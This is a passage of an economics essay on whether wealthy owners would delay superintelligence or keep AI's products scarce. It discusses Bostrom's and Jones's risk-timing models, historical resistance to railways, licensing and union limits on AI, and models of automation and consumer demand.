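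Bostrom points out that the delay could be very long if the people who control deployment are always drawn from those who are neither very old nor very sick. Each group would plan to launch in a few decades, when its members will need superintelligence, but by then younger people would have replaced them and would have their own reasons to wait. He thinks that competition would probably prevent this, and that the danger is greater if a single body controls the timing. Continued improvements in safety would also help, because the risk would eventually fall to a level that each new group would accept, even if that level stayed low.

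### Living longer without superintelligence

Old people have a reason to hurry only because nothing else is likely to keep them alive. If ordinary medicine or more limited AI could slow ageing first, they could wait. Bostrom gives the example of people who become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to put off AGI for 50 years, because most would still expect to be alive and the launch would be much safer.

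As an extreme case, suppose a rich person already has treatment that gives them a life expectancy of 1,400 years, and their life is already as good as it would be after the transition. Then *m*₀ equals *m*₁, *q*₀/*q*₁ equals one, and the stopping rule gives a *p*\* of zero, so the person shouldn't accept any risk. If life would be twice as good afterwards, they should launch after about 14 years, when the risk has fallen to 12%.

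A private cure for ageing would therefore give the rich a stronger reason than comfort to keep the present order. It could also set them against everyone who couldn't afford the treatment, who would keep dying at the old rate while superintelligence was delayed. A greedy person who wants both a longer life and the present order should fund anti-ageing research now and decide when they want superintelligence once the results are in. However, Bostrom warns against expecting much soon, because new treatments need long clinical trials.

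### Safety as a luxury

The discussion so far has treated the rich as differing from the poor only in how good their lives are. Economists have another reason to expect the rich to be more cautious. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones try to explain why health care's share of American resources rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. They argue that people soon tire of additional goods but not of being alive. Someone who already has two cars and a television gets less from a third car than from another year to enjoy what they have. As incomes rise, people therefore spend a growing share on staying alive. Hall and Jones project that the best share for the United States to spend on health could exceed 30% by the middle of this century.

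*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) applies the same idea to AI. In its simplest model, running an advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, an extra year of AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Jones values a year of that person's life at about $250,000, or about six times as much, so in this model the extra year is worth the risk.

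The result depends on how quickly satisfaction levels off as consumption rises. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, people should run the AI for 40 years, which raises survivors' consumption to 55 times its starting level but carries a one in three chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off like 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

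The model also implies a level of consumption above which a person should refuse to run the AI. That level is about $63,000 a year if satisfaction levels off quickly, and about $2.2 million a year if satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption. Many middle-class Americans consume more than the first figure, and a billionaire who owns a yacht probably consumes more than either. Jones concludes, as Bostrom does, that the rich should be much less willing than the poor to gamble their lives on higher living standards.

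If so, it is puzzling that rich people are paying to build the technology. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) wonders whether the explanation is that entrepreneurs are not very risk averse. People who become billionaires by starting companies have usually taken large risks and won, so they may be less cautious than economists assume the average person is. An heir or a salaried executive might be more cautious.

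People should accept more risk from AI if it would also lengthen their lives. In a second version of the model, Jones calculates the largest one-time risk people should accept to adopt AI. When satisfaction levels off quickly as consumption rises and AI brings only faster growth, the limit is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption raises it to only 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit is 29%.

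A very rich person who can already buy everything they want gains nothing from growth, and would accept almost no risk of extinction for it. Yet by Jones's formula, the same person should accept a risk of up to 25% to halve their death rate. Wealth makes their life more valuable to them, which gives them more reason both to fear extinction and to want medical progress. *The Value of Health and Longevity*, a paper on the economics of medical progress, shows that better health is worth more to society when people have higher lifetime incomes and are closer to the age at which disease begins. A rich person approaching that age has both reasons to want medical progress.

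People who value safety can also buy it directly instead of waiting for it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, the average person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual US GDP per person. He finds that spending at least 1% of national income every year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if nobody cares about future generations.

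Money spent on safety research may help a greedy owner more than money spent on delay. In the first row of the table, if the extra spending made the risk fall by 20% a year instead of 10%, the best wait would shrink from 11.6 years to 8.3, and the owner's risk of dying at launch would drop from 16% to about 10%. But funding the research is another collective action problem, since each owner would prefer that someone else pay for it.

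### Why an altruist might wait longer

In the simplest timing model, selfish people want superintelligence soon and generous people want to delay it, though one might expect generous people to want abundance for everyone as soon as possible. Bostrom mentions an earlier model of this kind, which compares the risk of a launch with the other dangers that humanity faces in the meantime, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. It considers only whether humanity survives and reaches a good future, not what happens to any particular person before then.

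If *h* is the yearly chance of disaster from those other dangers and *k* is the yearly rate at which the risk from AI falls, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *k*). Suppose *h* is 0.1% and *k* is 10%. Then an altruist should wait until the risk from AI is about 1%, which takes 39 years if it starts at 50%.

A selfish person should use their own chance of dying instead of humanity's, which is far lower. For someone with 40 years left, that chance is 2.5% a year, and the threshold is 20%. If the prize is so great that the years before it hardly matter, this person should launch after about nine years. A government that puts its chance of destruction in a nuclear war at 1% a year would fall in between, with a threshold of 9% and a wait of about 17 years.

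The selfish person launches 30 years before the altruist because almost all the harm from a failed launch falls on others. Someone who would be dead by the end of the century anyway would lose a few decades of life to extinction, while humanity would lose its whole future. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* argues more generally that someone who risks humanity for private gain will take more risk than is best for society.

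Not all altruists would be this patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and an altruist who cared only about people now alive would count those deaths heavily and arrive at something like Bostrom's averages. But greed alone is a poor reason to expect caution. If the rich do hold back superintelligence for decades, it may be because they care about their descendants or expect to lose their place in the world.

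### Objections to the model

Haggstrom objects most strongly to Bostrom leaving out future generations. He and many other people care about them, so a calculation that ignores them doesn't describe what is best even for the living. Bostrom does consider affection for others, but only for people who are alive. An old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while the grandchild may want an earlier one for the grandparent's sake, and Bostrom expects these preferences to roughly cancel out.

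The objection seems right about how societies should decide. It is weaker against using the model to predict what greedy actors want, because greedy actors by definition give little weight to anyone else. Real owners vary in how much they care about others. A founder who wants grandchildren, or wants the company to be remembered in a thousand years, has a reason to wait that the stopping rule leaves out.

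Haggstrom also doubts that people would accept such gambles even for themselves. He expects that the average person, if asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would answer rudely and consider even 1% too high. Insisting that they would take the bet if they understood their own interests is a kind of paternalism, which he rejects when everyone could die.

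He may well be right about the average person, but nobody needs the average person's agreement to build the technology. The timing depends on the attitudes of the few people who can influence it, and they may be unusual. Haggstrom is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Someone equally old and comfortable might look at the same odds and want to hurry, so we can't infer what a given owner prefers from age and wealth alone.

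His third complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent, a silence he calls elitist. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. He also fears that people will use the paper to justify rushing ahead, while Bostrom can always reply that it considers only one perspective and recommends no policy. Bostrom does say this plainly, but the fear is still reasonable, because someone who already wants to go faster for glory or profit could borrow the heart patient's argument and sound concerned for the sick.

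Other weaknesses matter more for predicting what greedy actors want. The calculations treat death as the worst outcome, but a failed launch might leave people alive in captivity or misery. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, every threshold in the table halves. The comfortable person with 40 years left would wait until the risk fell to 8%, which would take 18.5 years instead of 11.6. Someone with powerful enemies might take this possibility especially seriously, because a rival who controlled a superintelligence could do anything to them.

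Bostrom also assumes in his calculations that everyone gets the longer life if the launch succeeds. But a new treatment might go first, or only, to people who can pay or who have friends in charge. Poor people would then have less to gain from an early launch than he supposes, and a rich person who was sure of getting treated early would have relatively more reason to want one.

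## How incumbents can delay a technology or keep its products scarce

Premise 3 assumes that greedy actors who want the present economy to last have a way to prolong it. They could try to keep a technology from arriving, or they could let it arrive and control who may use what it makes. A canal company could delay a railway by persuading parliament to vote it down. If the company instead bought the railway and charged what the barges used to charge, merchants would get faster deliveries but none of the savings.

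### Why a monopolist may ignore an invention

Suppose a company has a market to itself and makes a profit of 80 a year. An invention would raise the profit available in that market to 100. The company would gain only 20 a year from it, because the new profit would replace the old one, while a newcomer with no existing profit to replace would gain the full 100. If developing the invention costs the equivalent of 50 a year, only the newcomer would develop it. Economists call this the replacement effect, and the idea goes back to a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow.

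The monopolist's lack of interest delays the invention only if nobody else can develop it. As *Product Innovation Incentives* points out, Arrow's result applies to a secure monopolist, who doesn't worry that a rival will develop the invention first. Once a newcomer is at work, the monopolist may have to choose between earning 100 with the invention and losing the market without it. For example, a company that earns its money from advertisements beside search results has little reason to build a chatbot that answers questions directly until somebody else builds one. *Product Innovation Incentives* also shows that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive to innovate when the invention is a better product rather than a cheaper way to make the old one.

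A monopolist who wants delay could also buy the invention and leave it unused. Suppose the newcomer would earn only 60 a year, because the old company would stay in the market and compete on price, and the old company's profit would fall to 10. The newcomer should sell the patent for anything above 60, and the monopolist would pay up to 70 to keep its 80, so they can agree on a price. If switching to the new method would then cost the monopolist more than the extra 20 a year it would bring in, the monopolist won't use the patent. This strategy works when there is one patent to buy, but it works badly when a dozen companies can each find their own way to the same result, as several have with AI.

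### Rulers who fear for their power

A company that can't buy out its rivals may ask the government to stop them. But the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson doubt that lost income is the usual cause of bans. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), they find relatively few cases in which people who stood to lose money blocked a major economic change. The Luddites, for example, were skilled weavers who lost their work to machines and failed to stop them. Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that a group strong enough to keep a technology out should usually be strong enough to let it in and tax it. They therefore expect resistance mainly from "political losers", people who hold power and think the technology will weaken it.

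Their model has a ruler who also owns the old industry, which the new technology would wipe out. Let *q* be the ruler's chance of staying in power after blocking the technology, and *s* the chance after letting it in. Power is worth *T*, the old industry earns *P*, and blocking costs *C*. A ruler who lets the technology in and stays in power can collect *G* by taxing it. The ruler should block if

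(*q* − *s*) × *T* + *P* − *s* × *G* > *C*

Suppose *T* is 100, *P* is 20, *G* is 40 and *C* is 5. A ruler who is sure to stay in power either way loses 20 in profit but gains 40 in tax, and so allows the technology. If allowing it cuts the ruler's chance of staying in power from 90% to 60%, the left-hand side is 26, which is more than *C*, so the ruler blocks it.

Acemoglu and Robinson had factories and railways in mind, and an economy run by AI could have far more to tax. If *G* were 1,000, the same ruler would allow the technology even with a 10% chance of staying in power. But satisfaction levels off as wealth grows. A ruler who is already rich and mainly values power would put a much higher value on *T*, and might still block the technology.

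The people who gain from the technology could in principle promise the ruler a generous pension, but the ruler could not enforce the promise after losing power. The two sides may therefore fail to make a deal that would have left both better off.

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that the rulers who block new technology are those who face moderate competition and are safe as long as nothing changes. Rulers with strong competitors welcome new technology because they will probably lose office if the economy stagnates. Very secure rulers can welcome it too, since it is unlikely to dislodge them. A threatening neighbour makes blocking less attractive, because a backward country is easier to invade.

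This adds to the earlier problem with premise 3, that the people who want delay may not be able to cause it. Ministers or party leaders could ban AI or hold up each new model for review, but they have the most reason to do so when they fear for their own positions, regardless of what happens to billionaires' shares.

### Railways in Austria and Russia

The main evidence for this theory comes from the nineteenth century. According to Acemoglu and Robinson's figures, in 1850 the United States had 14,518 km of railway track, Britain 9,797 km and Germany 5,856 km, while the Habsburg Empire had 1,357 km and Russia 501 km.

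Acemoglu and Robinson trace the Habsburg delay to Emperor Francis I, who feared another French Revolution. High officials thought industry would create a working class with revolutionary ideas, so they opposed large enterprises and tried to keep people on the land. Francis rejected plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". The empire did not get its first steam railway until after he died in 1835, and the government began to promote industry vigorously only after the revolution of 1848.

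Russia under Nicholas I (1825–1855) looks similar. His finance minister, Count Kankrin, complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel". In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the state feared that factories would gather revolutionary workers in the cities and that railways would let them move around. Defeat in the Crimean War then showed how vulnerable a backward Russia was, and Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, built railways and freed the serfs. The old regime's fear had been reasonable, since the new industrial working class helped to bring about the revolution of 1905.

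Landowners in Britain and Germany also stood to lose from industry, which eventually lowered rents and land prices. But they expected to stay in power and mostly didn't resist. British landowners could rely on the House of Lords until after 1906. In Prussia, the landed nobles allied with the industrialists and got protection for their crops.

Historians dispute much of this. Francis himself approved a horse-drawn railway in September 1824, according to History of Railroad's *Second Railway in Continental Europe*. *Into an Uncertain Future* (2009) describes how the first trains from Vienna reached Brno on 7 July 1839, when Francis's conservative chancellor, Metternich, was still in office. By 1846 Austria had 1,367 km of track, almost as much as the 1,459 km in France, which Acemoglu and Robinson leave out of their comparison.

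Evidence in Cvrcek's *Was the Industrial Revolution censored in Austria before 1848?* suggests that the old regime slowed industry, mainly by censoring the press and neglecting technical education. Economic historians who reconstructed the empire's industrial output found no break in its growth around 1848. Cvrcek accepts their finding but thinks output is the wrong place to look for the regime's effect. Cvrcek tested 259 data series covering 1815 to 1875. Those for economic activity show no break, but those for technical knowledge, such as the number of periodicals and technical schools, rise sharply between 1848 and 1851. In Bohemia, steam engines then spread fastest in the districts that had gained most from the reforms.

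In Russia, Tsar Nicholas I may have supported railways. Nefedov (2021), in *On the formation of the phenomenon of the economic lag of Russia*, finds no support for the idea that the nobility held industry back. Nicholas wanted railways for military reasons, while Kankrin and other ministers thought railways would lose money competing with waterways. The opponents Kolpakov studies in *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role* also objected to the cost. According to a review of Richard Haywood's *The Beginnings of Railway Development in Russia* (1969), Nicholas overruled the pessimists. Russia built at least two lines during his reign, a short one to Tsarskoe Selo and a long one from St Petersburg to Moscow, although Acemoglu and Robinson write that it built only one.

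Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation for the differences between these countries speculative. Officials could have caused much of Russia's delay because they distrusted the finances of a new technology, without any fear for their power. If fear did play a part, the rulers got what they wanted, since Francis and Nicholas both ruled until they died and the revolutions came later. A ruler who expects AI to cure ageing has less reason to be satisfied with ruling until death.

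### Charging for abundance

Someone who can't block a technology may still be able to charge for everything it makes. Frase (2010), in *Anti-Star Trek*, considers an extreme case. In the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, replicators copy any object without human labour, energy is practically free and nobody needs money. Frase asks how a society with replicators could still run on money, profit and class power.

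In Frase's imagined society, companies use intellectual property to keep products scarce. Someone who sells you a cup of coffee can't tell you how to drink it, but the owner of a patent or copyright can forbid you to copy a design, even with your own machine. People buy a replicator under a licence that forbids them to copy the machine itself. They then pay again each time they use it, so anyone who makes a cup of hot Earl Grey owes a fee to the company that owns its pattern. Making tea without paying is illegal, like pirating music.

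People would need an income to pay these fees, but machines would have taken over production. Frase identifies four kinds of work that would remain. Some people would design new things to replicate, although one design can serve everyone and many people invent for fun. Lawyers would fight over infringements. Marketers would try to make one company's patterns more popular than another's. Guards would protect the property of the rich and watch for illegal copying, much of it in people's homes. Frase doubts that these jobs would employ enough people, since software could do much of the legal work and marketing, and robots could do the policing.

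The owners therefore run short of paying customers. They could tax themselves and hand out the money, either as a guaranteed income or as wages for meaningless work. But each company would resist the tax because it would rather the others paid. Printing money would reduce the owners' wealth through inflation, and lending to customers would only postpone the problem. Frase expects stagnation and crisis, but he assumes that the owners need a mass of customers.

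The economist Robin Hanson is much less alarmed. In *Why Hate Anti-Star Trek?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that better designs would be the main source of value in such a world, and that licence fees would pay the people who create them. People who didn't want to pay could use old or donated designs. He also thinks Frase underestimates the work involved in finding a good design. People have to make and test many candidates and learn from the failures, which could use up practically unlimited labour.

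Hanson's remark about old designs bears on the argument about greed because patents generally last 20 years. Unless the law changed, a patient person could have most patented inventions for free by living 20 years behind everyone else. To keep charging such people, patent owners would have to keep extending their rights or keep inventing things that people couldn't bear to wait for. Hanson's point about labour is weaker if AI does the searching for designs, because the fees would then go to whoever owned the computers. One of his readers asked why designers should collect a fee for every copy when they did the work only once. A single payment could reward the designer without making the tea scarce.

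Someone would also have to enforce the licences. A reader of Frase's essay objected in 2013 that copying is much harder to police than burglary, and that a few people making unlicensed replicators could create a general disregard for the law. Another reader answered that this is why the United States has the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which makes it illegal to break the digital locks on copyrighted works. Music companies survived file-sharing partly by selling subscriptions cheap and convenient enough to compete with it. Owners of replicator patterns might do the same. They would still make money, but the public would live in near abundance.

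### Pointless jobs

The anthropologist David Graeber claimed that a large part of the economy already consists of the kind of meaningless work Frase mentions. In a 2013 essay and later in the book *Bullshit Jobs*, he argued that technology could have given people a 15-hour week. He thought pointless jobs had multiplied instead, partly because a population with free time is dangerous to those in power. If he was right, the rich might keep people in office jobs long after machines had made those jobs unnecessary.

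Graeber's supporters often cite a 2015 British poll in which 37% of workers said their jobs made no meaningful contribution to the world. But in a large European survey from the same year, the sociologists Soffia, Wood and Burchell found that only about 5% of workers said they rarely or never felt they did useful work, a share that had been falling for a decade. The sociologist Simon Walo later found a share of 19% in American data. Workers in finance and sales were especially likely to call their jobs useless, so Graeber may have been right about some occupations.

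These surveys measure what people think of their jobs and can't show why the jobs exist. But the motive Graeber suggests has the same weakness as Frase's tax. A greedy bank would sack 500 employees who do nothing, because it pays all their wages while every rich person in the country benefits from a quieter population.

### Licences for therapists and lawyers

One of Frase's readers recalled *Pandora's Millions*, a 1945 story by George O. Smith in which replicators make goods worthless, but people with appendicitis still need a doctor. AI may be able to supply the doctor's advice too. People who sell advice would then need the law to keep it scarce, and professional licensing already protects many of them by barring anyone without a licence from certain kinds of work.

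Therapists have had some success in limiting AI therapy. Illinois and Nevada restricted it in 2025, and five more states did so in 2026, mostly by using their power to license mental health professionals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). The Illinois law allows AI to do administrative and supporting work but not to act as a therapist (Gizmodo, *Illinois Bans AI From Providing Therapy*). California has considered a similar bill. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists three associations as the bill's sponsors, including one for the state's psychologists and one for its marriage and family therapists.

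Therapists gain from laws that bar AI from providing therapy. They can use AI to finish their paperwork faster and still charge the same for an hour, because AI can't legally undercut their price. Patients may gain too, because a chatbot that handles a suicidal person badly can do terrible harm, and therapists' associations may care about that as much as about fees.

The laws probably delay less than they seem to. *HB26-1195* (2026), as summarised by the Colorado General Assembly, still allows tools for self-help, coaching and journaling if they don't diagnose or treat disorders and make clear that they can't replace clinical care. A company may therefore be able to offer a fairly similar conversation under another name.

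Lawyers have not kept AI out of the courts. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in more than 18% of filings by people who represented themselves. The share has risen every year since ChatGPT came out. In October 2026, the insurer Nippon Life was still suing OpenAI after a woman who had settled a disability claim tried to reopen it, allegedly with ChatGPT's help. The court in Illinois has to decide whether the alleged help counts as practising law without a licence, under a statute from the mid-1800s. If Nippon wins, lawyers would benefit, and so would insurers, who can expect more claims when anyone can produce a legal brief for almost nothing.

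A bill in New York would go further by letting people sue the owner of a chatbot that gave substantive advice of a kind reserved for licensed professionals, as Yolin (2026) explains in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*. According to the law firm Dechert, owners would be liable even if they told users that they were talking to an AI. The bill reached its third reading in the state senate in March 2026, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

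In England, by contrast, the regulator of solicitors approved an AI-based law firm in 2025, and the firm has since won in court, as Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports. Licensing therefore doesn't have to protect human workers. If regulators approved very few such firms, the owners could replace their lawyers with AI and still charge nearly as much as a human solicitor. This would closely resemble Frase's society, except that licences would keep the service scarce instead of patents.

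### Union contracts

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have won stronger protection than the lawyers have. After a three-day strike in October 2024, their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, negotiated a contract that runs until September 2030. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* describes the terms. Employers may bring in new technology only after talks, a 30-day demonstration and mutual consent, with binding arbitration if the two sides can't agree. They must repeat the process at every terminal, and the technology may not reduce the number of workers or their hours. AI may not do clerical work. Each yard crane must have a worker, who may operate it remotely if they oversee the whole job.

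The dockworkers' contract covers about 25,000 workers, and Fortune (2025) reports that top hourly pay will rise from $39 to $63. Employers got six years without a strike and can still automate some tasks. An industry expert in Day Pitney's *Experts Say Tentative Dockworkers Deal Strikes Balance* notes that several West Coast terminals are already fully or almost fully automated, so the contract has probably delayed automation that is already feasible. But it also raises the wages of the workers it protects, so employers will have even more to gain from replacing them in 2030.

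This case is hard to reconcile with the argument that greedy owners will prolong the present economy. The port operators wanted the machines, and the workers kept them out with President Trump's support. People who live on wages have the clearest reason to keep an economy that pays them, and these workers had enough power to act on it.

Few workers are in such a strong position. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) describes how unionised reporters at Politico took their managers to arbitration over inaccurate AI tools, which the managers then dismantled. At ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, managers have to negotiate before they use new AI tools. But unions represent only 11.2% of American workers, 4.4% of people in computer occupations and 1.1% of people in finance, whose work is much easier to hand to a chatbot than the work of unloading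 a ship.

Some union rules protect certain workers while their occupation shrinks. In 2023, Hollywood's writers won limits on AI that kept it from replacing senior writers. But writing rooms still shrank, and some showrunners got AI assistants in place of staff, the media scholar Erin Hill told Bloomberg Government for *Hollywood, Pro Sports Union Talks Primed to Rally Labor in 2026*.

Other rules are closer to licence fees. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, actors' negotiations in 2026 focused on their likenesses and voices, and writers' negotiations on the use of their work, including to train AI. An actor who can refuse to let a studio make a digital replica can also sell permission for one. The studio then gets its replica, and the actor collects a small fee for work the replica does.

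### Copying an AI model

AI companies also have products to protect, and copying threatens them more than it threatens drug companies. A competitor can train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation and is much cheaper than repeating the original research. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from building competing models this way, but in January 2025 it said there were signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done so. DeepSeek had just released its R1 model with open weights, so anyone could download the model and run it on their own computers.

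A rule like OpenAI's is difficult to enforce. The company has to pick out the copying from millions of ordinary questions, and then find a court or government that can punish a foreign firm. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. This benefits people who want a capable model without paying OpenAI for it. OpenAI can still charge for whatever its newest model does better than the free ones, but only until someone else catches up. To keep earning that rent, it has to keep improving its models, which gives it a reason to speed up.

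Physical products are easier to keep scarce than software. A drug company can find out who is making its pills, and a regulator can refuse to approve a copy. AI might design a different molecule that does the same job without infringing the patent, but testing it on patients would still take years. An owner could therefore profit more from artificial scarcity in medicines than in software, at least while trials remain slow.

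Some things stay scarce without legal protection. Hanson pointed out that replicators would need matter and energy. Similarly, running an AI model takes chips and electricity, even if people can copy the model freely. The owner of a data centre can charge for its use without holding any patent on AI. Open weights may even increase the owner's business, because they give more people a reason to rent the computers.

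## Whether owners need people as customers

A patent earns nothing unless somebody can pay the licence fee. Frase's imagined owners ran short of customers for this reason. Many people think real owners would too, and conclude that even very greedy owners will have to keep paying the public wages, or give them an income, because otherwise nobody could buy their products. If so, greedy owners would preserve a large part of the present economy.

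### The robots that don't buy cars

The best-known version of this claim is a story about Henry Ford II, the head of the Ford car company, and Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union. Ford shows Reuther around a newly automated factory and asks how he will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars.

The exchange probably didn't happen in that form. O'Toole (2014), in *Quote in the News*, cites research by the website Quote Investigator, which found that Reuther claimed to have had a similar conversation in the early 1950s, but with an unnamed company official. The earliest evidence comes from a union conference on automation in November 1954.

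Reuther's joke is poor advice for a single company. Suppose a carmaker employs 100,000 people, and each buys one of its cars every five years. If it makes $5,000 profit on each car, it earns $100 million a year from sales to its own staff. If it pays them $50,000 a year each, their wages cost $5 billion a year. A carmaker that could replace them all cheaply would save far more in wages than it lost in profit from those sales.

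The question is harder to dismiss if every company replaces its staff, because each company's former employees were also the other companies' customers.

### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry of *N* identical firms. Each firm can give a task to a worker at wage *w* or to AI at cost *c*, so replacing a worker saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's products. Those who lose their jobs recover a share *η* of their lost income, from new work or from benefits. In the basic version, owners buy none of the industry's products. Each replacement therefore reduces the industry's sales by

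*ℓ* = *λ* × (1 − *η*) × *w*

The firms make the same quantity of goods whoever does the work, and prices fall until everything sells. Any lost revenue is therefore lost profit, and the firms share the loss equally. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the loss. Other firms bear the rest, which is called a demand externality.

Suppose an industry has ten firms. A worker at one of them earns 100, spends half of it on the industry's products and couldn't find another job if replaced. AI can do the work for 60. Replacing the worker saves the firm 40 but costs the ten firms a combined 50 in lost profit. The firm's own share of that loss is 5, so it gains 35. The other nine lose 45 in total, which leaves the group 10 worse off. If every firm replaces one worker, each saves 40, loses 50 and ends up 10 poorer.

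Even firms that foresee the loss would replace workers, because each replacement brings a firm an extra 35 whatever its rivals do. Nine of the ten firms could agree to keep their workers, since together they would bear 45 of the loss from each replacement. But any member would gain 35 by breaking the agreement, and the others couldn't easily see how much of its work it had automated. By the time they found out, the firm might have spent too much on the new system to go back to using workers.

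Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add a cost that rises as a firm automates more of its work. If *k* measures how steeply the cost rises, each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. The firms' joint profit would be highest at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, or at zero if that is negative. With *k* at 100, the ten firms automate 35% of their tasks, although their joint profit would be highest if they automated none. If the cost of AI falls from 60 to 30, they automate 65%, and the share that maximizes joint profit is 20%.

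More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage. In the example, a monopolist would bear the whole loss of 50, so it would keep the worker. One of two firms would gain 15 by replacing the worker, and one of a hundred would gain 39.5. Better AI also makes the problem worse. If AI produces more per task than a worker, each firm hopes to take sales from its rivals by automating, but they all expand together and no firm's share grows. Falling wages make workers less expensive to keep but leave them with less to spend.

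This partly supports the idea that greedy owners would preserve jobs. Owners as a group may want to keep more workers than they do, but competition stops them. In this example, though, even owners who coordinated perfectly would want to replace the worker once AI cost less than 50, because the industry gets back only 50 of the 100 it pays in wages. If AI cost 10, replacing the worker would save 90 and lose 50. The need for customers is therefore a better reason to hold back AI that saves little on wages than AI that is very cheap.

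### Why a basic income doesn't slow the layoffs

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on automation can solve the problem in their model. The government charges a firm for the harm each replacement does to other firms, which is *ℓ* × (1 − 1/*N*), or 45 in the example. Replacing a worker then costs the firm 45 in tax and 5 in lost sales, which is more than the 40 it saves, so it keeps the worker. If AI becomes cheap enough for a replacement to raise the firms' joint profit, the firm will still replace the worker and pay the tax.

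A basic income doesn't change a firm's incentive to automate. Suppose it raises every firm's sales by 200. A firm gets the extra 200 whether or not it replaces a worker, so it still gains 35 by replacing one. Higher profits might also attract new firms into the industry, which would reduce each firm's share of the sales lost to automation and encourage more of it.

This result applies to payments that everyone receives. Payments made only to people who have lost their jobs shrink the problem, as does retraining that gets them new jobs. If the worker in the example recovered half the lost income, the industry would lose 25 in sales instead of 50, and replacing the worker would leave the firms 15 better off as a group.

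A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. A 30% tax takes 10.5 of the firm's gain of 35 and leaves 24.5. Because the tax takes the same proportion of profit whatever the firm does, the choice that is more profitable before tax is also more profitable after it.

An automation tax would be harder to collect than a profit tax, because the government would have to measure how much work each firm had automated. Firms might also move the work to a country without the tax. But if the model is right, greedy owners have a reason to lobby for the tax, provided their competitors have to pay it too.

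### A slump in the whole economy

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, extend the question from one industry to a whole economy. In their model, workers spend everything they earn. Capitalists, who own the machines, save much of their income because they like holding wealth. When AI lets machines do more of the work, income shifts from workers to capitalists, so less of it is spent. Unless something else raises spending, firms sell less and workers lose their jobs, even though the economy could produce more than before.

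In one simulation, capital's share of income rises from 40% to 43%, and the economy becomes able to produce 10% more. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output eventually falls by about 7% instead. Workers' income drops by about 12%, while owners' income stays the same because they receive a larger share of a smaller economy.

Owners would do much better without the slump. The same formulas imply that if the central bank kept everyone employed, owners' income would eventually rise by about 18% and workers' by about 4.5%. So these owners have a selfish reason to want more spending, though they can get through the slump without it.

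The central bank can raise spending by cutting interest rates, which encourages capitalists to consume and invest more. Early in the simulated boom, consumption falls, most sharply among workers, but capitalists' investment in new machines more than offsets the drop. Workers consume more than before only after output has grown.

Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties with relying on interest rates. At first, automation reduces the demand for workers, so keeping them all employed requires their real wages to fall. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so the central bank has to let prices rise instead. Later, the interest rate needed to keep everyone employed may fall below zero, and the central bank can't cut its rate that far.

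Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest that the government pay part of firms' wage bills, funded by a tax on capitalists. This would hold down prices by making workers cheaper to employ, and would give workers more to spend. They stress that they aren't predicting a slump, and that the outcome depends on what governments and central banks do.

### What owners get in return

In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, the LessWrong user cousin_it (2026) rejects the idea that owners need the public's demand at all. The user's example is someone with a lot of food who could feed it to lions, which would provide plenty of demand but give very little back. Businesses want customers for what they can get in exchange, and at present most customers have something to offer because they work.

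Owners do not gain from sales when they supply the customers' money themselves, but this is easy to miss because the sales still appear as profit. Suppose the government takes 100 in tax from a factory owner and gives it to people who spend it on the factory's goods, which cost 60 to make. The owner's books show sales of 100 and a profit of 40. But the sales only return the 100 paid in tax, so the owner is 60 worse off than if they had kept both the money and the goods.

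One owner can still profit from a basic income if other owners pay for it. If this owner's share of the tax were 10, the sale would leave the owner 30 better off. A supermarket owner might therefore campaign for a basic income, expecting the owners of chipmakers to pay most of the tax. But owners as a group would lose what it cost to make the goods they handed over.

The same is true of wages for work that owners no longer need. If every firm in the country joined one cartel and kept paying staff it didn't need, the cartel might get nearly all the wages back through sales, but it would have to give up goods each time.

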